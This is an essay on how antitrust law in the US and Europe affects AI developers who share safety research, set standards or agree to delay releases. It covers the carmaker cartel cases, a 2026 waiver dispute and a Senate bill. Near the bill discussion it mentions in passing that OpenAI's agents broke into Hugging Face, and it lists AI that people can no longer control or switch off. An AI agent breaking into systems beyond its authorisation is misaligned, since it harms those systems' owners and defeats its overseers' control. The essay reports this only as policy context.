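Requiring incident reports produces knowledge only if someone compares the reports and shares the lessons. Even a short report can help rivals if they see it quickly, as OpenAI's first announcement helped Anthropic. Published accounts of the plan mention reporting rules but do not make clear who would receive or analyse the reports.

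Certifying auditors and defining how companies should keep their earlier promises would create only common rules, though these could make free riding harder. Confidentiality would normally prevent an auditor who saw an excellent safeguard at Google from explaining it to OpenAI.

Hassabis also wanted frontier developers to spend enough on safety research. A company could meet that requirement with work it never published. The body could instead use part of its members' fees to pay for research shared with all of them, much as Trout proposed for a mutual insurer. No such fund appears among the body's reported functions.

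The White House accord would produce even less shared research, since each audit covers only one company. But its signatories agreed to meet regularly to improve safety standards and best practices, and could use those meetings to share their auditors' findings.

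## Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Competitors who meet to share safety research could also agree to do less of it. Antitrust law forbids most agreements not to compete, and authorities in the United States and Europe have used it against carmakers that cooperated on reducing pollution.

### Carmakers and pollution

By the early 1950s scientists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. In 1955 the American carmakers agreed, through their trade association, to share their patents on pollution-control devices without charging royalties. This looks like what supporters of shared safety research recommend, since any company that invented a better device would let the others use it.

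In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and its four largest members, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution-control devices and to install them only on a date they all accepted. One device fed fumes from the crankcase back into the engine, which burned them. According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted it to cars across the country for the 1962 model year, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963. They also allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. They did so on the 1966 models, after the state approved devices made by outside companies.

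The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls, ended the patent-sharing agreement, and made them license the patents to anyone free of charge. It also restricted exchanges of confidential technical information. Because there was no trial, no court tested the government's claims or established how much smog the alleged agreement had caused.

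The patent agreement could have slowed research even if the companies had never discussed dates. Sharing spreads an invention faster once it exists, but a carmaker that had to give every invention to its rivals would gain no lead from it and could get theirs for free, so it had little reason to spend money on research.

The European case is better documented because the companies admitted what they had done. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can remove more nitrogen oxides, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on tank sizes and how far cars could travel between refills, and assured each other that none would clean its exhaust much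 better than the law required.

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, with no price-fixing or division of customers. The Commission didn't have to show how much extra pollution resulted, because European law treats such agreements as harmful in themselves.

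The companies' offence was agreeing on how clean a car should be. The Commission told them that they had been free to standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and jointly develop software for dosing it.

AI developers could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose they agree to test every new model for 30 days. If each remains free to test for longer, the agreement sets a minimum and the public probably benefits. But if they also understand that nobody will advertise a 60-day test or make the others look careless, 30 days also becomes the maximum, because a developer that would have tested for longer no longer has a reason to do so.

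### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the two ways courts apply it. They condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output usually fall into this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

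Safety may not count as a benefit under the second test. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who never bought the product. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

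People harmed by an illegal agreement between companies can sue for three times their loss, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of what the companies did.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, originally passed in 1984, reduces this risk by requiring courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss. The act does not cover unnecessary exchanges of information about prices or costs, and it generally does not protect partners who restrict each other's research outside the venture, as the American carmakers allegedly did.

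The size of the damages can determine whether a firm shares safety research. In the earlier illustration of firms A and B, A gained 5 by sharing its safety technique. Suppose A's lawyers see a 1 percent chance of losing a lawsuit over the exchange, in which the plaintiff proves a loss of 200. Triple damages would be 600, for an average cost of 6, so sharing would leave A 1 worse off and it would keep the technique to itself. If A notified the government and owed only 200, the average cost would fall to 2 at the same chance of losing, and A would gain 3 by sharing.

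However, the act suits planned projects better than urgent warnings. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane point out that researchers who discover a danger often need to contact their counterparts immediately and have no formal agreement to give notice of. The law firm Holland & Knight also thinks the act only partly protects agreements to slow AI development.

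The nearest precedent for urgent warnings comes from computer security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to tell competitors about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies declared that the law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. According to an analysis on Mondaq, their statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and the defences against it, but not prices, output or business plans. The statement could not stop private lawsuits, but in 2015 Congress passed a law that protected such sharing from them too.

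Guidance on other kinds of cooperation has since become scarcer. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complains that they offered no replacement. ProMarket reports that the agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were still working on it in July.

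### How the rules apply to AI developers

Sharing a vulnerability carries the least legal risk. If Google sends OpenAI a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's model, neither company gives up any freedom to compete, and the reasoning behind the 2014 statement applies almost unchanged. The risk rises if the message also reveals when Google will release its next model or what it will charge. A company can reduce this risk by letting researchers send technical details but not business information, much as MITRE removes airlines' names from flight data.

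Acting together on shared information can be harder to defend than sharing it. Two developers may tell each other that an account seems to be copying their models, and each may then independently decide to close it. But if they agree in advance to refuse service to the same customer, they may be organising a boycott, even if their suspicions are correct.

Joint research is usually lawful too. OpenAI and Anthropic could build a tool for detecting deceptive models, notify the government, and remain free to develop better tools separately. They would face more legal risk if they promised to stop competing on such tools, or agreed that neither would use one before the other was ready. Promises of this kind were central to the smog case.

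Courts generally accept common testing standards because customers benefit from products that are comparable and safe. Companies risk antitrust liability when they use a standard to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to vote down a plastic alternative. The steel makers argued that plastic pipes were a fire hazard, but a jury found that they had broken antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

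That case is a warning for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. If the body wrote a test that open models could hardly pass, developers of those models might claim that safety was a pretext. The research act limits damages for standards organisations that are open to interested parties and balance their interests, but this protection does not cover participating companies. The three companies would therefore have a legal as well as a political reason to give their rivals a say.

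An agreed delay is by far the riskiest of the four acts, since it looks like an agreement to limit output. Schnabel and Crane think a court might condemn it outright. Felstead applies the rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. He compares three versions:

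- Each company decides for itself whether to stop. This raises little concern, because antitrust law requires an agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits another's output.
- The companies formally promise each other to stop. This carries the greatest risk of condemnation outright.

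Felstead's comparison implies that the features that make developers trust a pause more also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. These features are definite promises, the ability to check on each other, and penalties for anyone who cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race, companies can sometimes hold back together without a contract if each can see what the other is doing. This kind of arrangement would carry less legal risk, though lawyers would still want to know how the companies got the information.

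Antitrust risk also depends on the form of the agreement. Holland & Knight distinguishes a joint promise to slow down from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies avoids the antitrust problem because each company can admit them on its own. A law requiring all developers to stop at a certain level of danger would also avoid it, since developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

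### The waiver dispute

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers coordinate their pace and acknowledged that this might break the law. He suggested that the government mediate between the companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Officials would not have to join these conversations.

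OpenAI was less worried. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Lehane also thought they needed no exemption.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

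The plaintiffs have a difficult case. They must show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising an essay may not count as one. They probably also need to show that they would have had better models without it. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without the deals. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to defend, and this one shows that private plaintiffs will sue without waiting for the government to act.

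Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic to a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the two to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both. Some lawmakers and smaller companies shared his concern about strengthening the largest developers, according to PYMNTS.

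Mondaq reports the views of three other current and former officials. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". His department was considering new guidance. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that they need no exemption for legitimate joint work on safety "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

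Khan and Kanter are probably right about exchanging jailbreaks or testing each other's models. However, they headed the two agencies that withdrew the guidelines in 2024, so they helped create some of the uncertainty that companies complain about. Amodei's request was also different, because he wanted rivals to coordinate how fast they develop AI, which none of these officials had clearly said was lawful.

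The companies' request may not have stayed narrow. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that in early October AI companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A waiver for discussing jailbreaks would give them little power over customers, but an exemption for slowing development could let the leading companies protect their position during the slowdown, especially if competitors outside the agreement depended on them for models or computing power.

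For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting officials weigh safety against competition, because they have no expertise in safety and might then have to consider many other aims unrelated to competition.

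Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Schnabel and Crane reply that these answers often take months. The agencies can work faster, though. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about cooperation on public health within seven days.

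### The Banks and Schiff bill

Congress had been considering an exemption before Amodei asked for a waiver. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would protect companies when they share information about serious AI security risks or help each other with them. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

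The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious damage to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or switch off
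- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
- unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries

The list would cover the loss of control over OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, at least if the loss was substantial. It would not normally cover false statements, flattery or bias, which harm more people every day but do not threaten catastrophe. Companies could still share research on those problems, but only existing law would protect them.

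Companies could still be sued under the bill. A company would have to prove in court that it had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A company that received information from a rival would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the covered risks, even if the companies had meant well.

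| What developers do | Protection under the bill |
|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | A defence in court if it concerns a listed risk |
| Do joint research | The same, but a method that also improves products might fall outside it |
| Write a common testing standard | Unclear, though a standard that delays releases could qualify with advance notice |
| Agree to delay releases | A defence if they notify the Justice Department first |

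The condition about purpose could exclude some of the most valuable research. Two companies developing a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback today would struggle to prove that commercial benefits played almost no part. The condition is still sensible because without it companies could describe almost any joint project as safety work.

The rules on delays are weaker. Companies would have to describe the danger and the planned restriction to the Justice Department in advance, but the bill requires neither a waiting period nor the department's approval. The notice would also stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not know that several leading companies had agreed to postpone their models, or why.

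The sponsors' summary, Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), says that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. The bill's text explicitly says so only for information and assistance, not for agreed delays. A company that used a delay to raise prices would still lose its protection if a court found that safety was not the exclusive purpose. The exclusion of boycotts could also hinder developers that want to jointly shut out suspected copiers, although they might argue they were limiting the use of AI to reduce a listed risk.

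Schnabel and Crane make the most detailed case for the bill. They helped develop an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors' offices and supports the bill. They argue that agency guidance would be useful but would not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state law. The subscribers' lawsuit later gave this argument some support.

They also argue that some precautions work only if several companies take them. If one developer releases a model only to trusted customers, to make it harder for Chinese companies to copy, those companies could still copy a similar model that a competitor sells to everyone. Developers might also want to give the government more than 30 days to test a model, but each might fear losing sales if it did so alone. In both cases the companies would have to agree on a delay, which is the kind of agreement that carries the most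 legal risk under antitrust law.

The example of copying also shows why Ferguson is suspicious. Keeping models from Chinese competitors could make Americans safer, but it would protect the companies' sales too. Google is among the bill's supporters. A court would have to decide whether the commercial motive was insubstantial, and a company's internal messages might be the only good evidence.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee as S. 5105, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)*. Its sponsors also tried to put an exemption into the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. They had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). By September, Gold was writing that they had "sought" to add it, which suggests that it had been dropped during negotiations.

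Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so it could still restore the exemption. Otherwise S. 5105 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which may help Schiff and George Whitesides, a Democratic sponsor of the House version, but Democrats have also promised closer oversight of AI companies.

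An American exemption would not protect frontier developers from European law, because they sell their models in Europe. The diesel case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement to hold back technical progress even if the companies never discuss prices.

### Whether legal doubt has stopped any sharing

The best evidence that antitrust law has discouraged cooperation on safety comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. Schnabel and Crane quote his testimony that the Forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to detect copying, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Meserole was in a position to know, and he identified a specific discussion that had not happened. But he was speaking to Congress on behalf of companies that would benefit from clearer protection, and that discussion concerned their revenue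 as well as safety.

His account is consistent with the exchange of information about copying that Bloomberg Law reported in April 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared warning signs despite legal doubt, but that doubt apparently discouraged a joint response. The law similarly distinguishes between telling a competitor about a suspicious customer and agreeing with it on what to do.

Other evidence is less direct. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers often say in private that company lawyers have held back cooperation. They also cite a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that lawyers would prevent most contact between ordinary researchers at different companies. According to Lawfare, the perception of risk alone can deter cautious companies. These claims are plausible because lawyers are unlikely to be criticized for forbidding a harmless conversation,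 but permitting an illegal one may cost the company a lot of money. But nobody has counted the conversations lawyers stopped or established how many would have been useful.

The International Center for Law & Economics points out that such losses are hard to see because they consist of projects that companies never start. It mentions a suggestion that antitrust concerns may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. The companies may also have had commercial reasons, since a developer has a clear interest in not showing an unreleased model to its closest competitor. The limit on the exercise is therefore weak evidence of antitrust law's effect, unless the companies had proposed to test unreleased models and lawyers had refused.

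Several events suggest that antitrust law is not the main obstacle. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google continued planning their standards body after the subscribers sued. Companies in the car and self-driving industries also share little, and the interviews with their employees point mainly to fear of revealing commercial secrets, which an antitrust exemption would not address.

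Companies also have reason to exaggerate their legal worries, because blaming antitrust law sounds better than admitting that a safety method is too valuable to give away. A developer could make its worries more convincing by asking the Justice Department to review a specific exchange, such as tests of a competitor's unreleased models, and publishing the answer. If the department approved the exchange and the companies still did not go ahead with it, antitrust law would no longer be a good explanation.

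The fear has some basis, however. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they reached a deal with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. The carmakers had agreed to pollute less, the opposite of the offence in the smog and diesel cases. The department closed the investigation about five months later without taking action.

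Legal doubt therefore seems to matter most for joint action, especially agreed delays, where the companies would give up sales and the law is strictest. For exchanges of technical warnings, the evidence suggests that legal doubt makes companies more cautious and adds to their legal fees but does not prevent sharing altogether. Guidance modelled on the 2014 statement would probably remove much of that caution. It would not settle whether competitors may agree to slow down, because a court could still reject safety as a justification even if the agencies accepted it.
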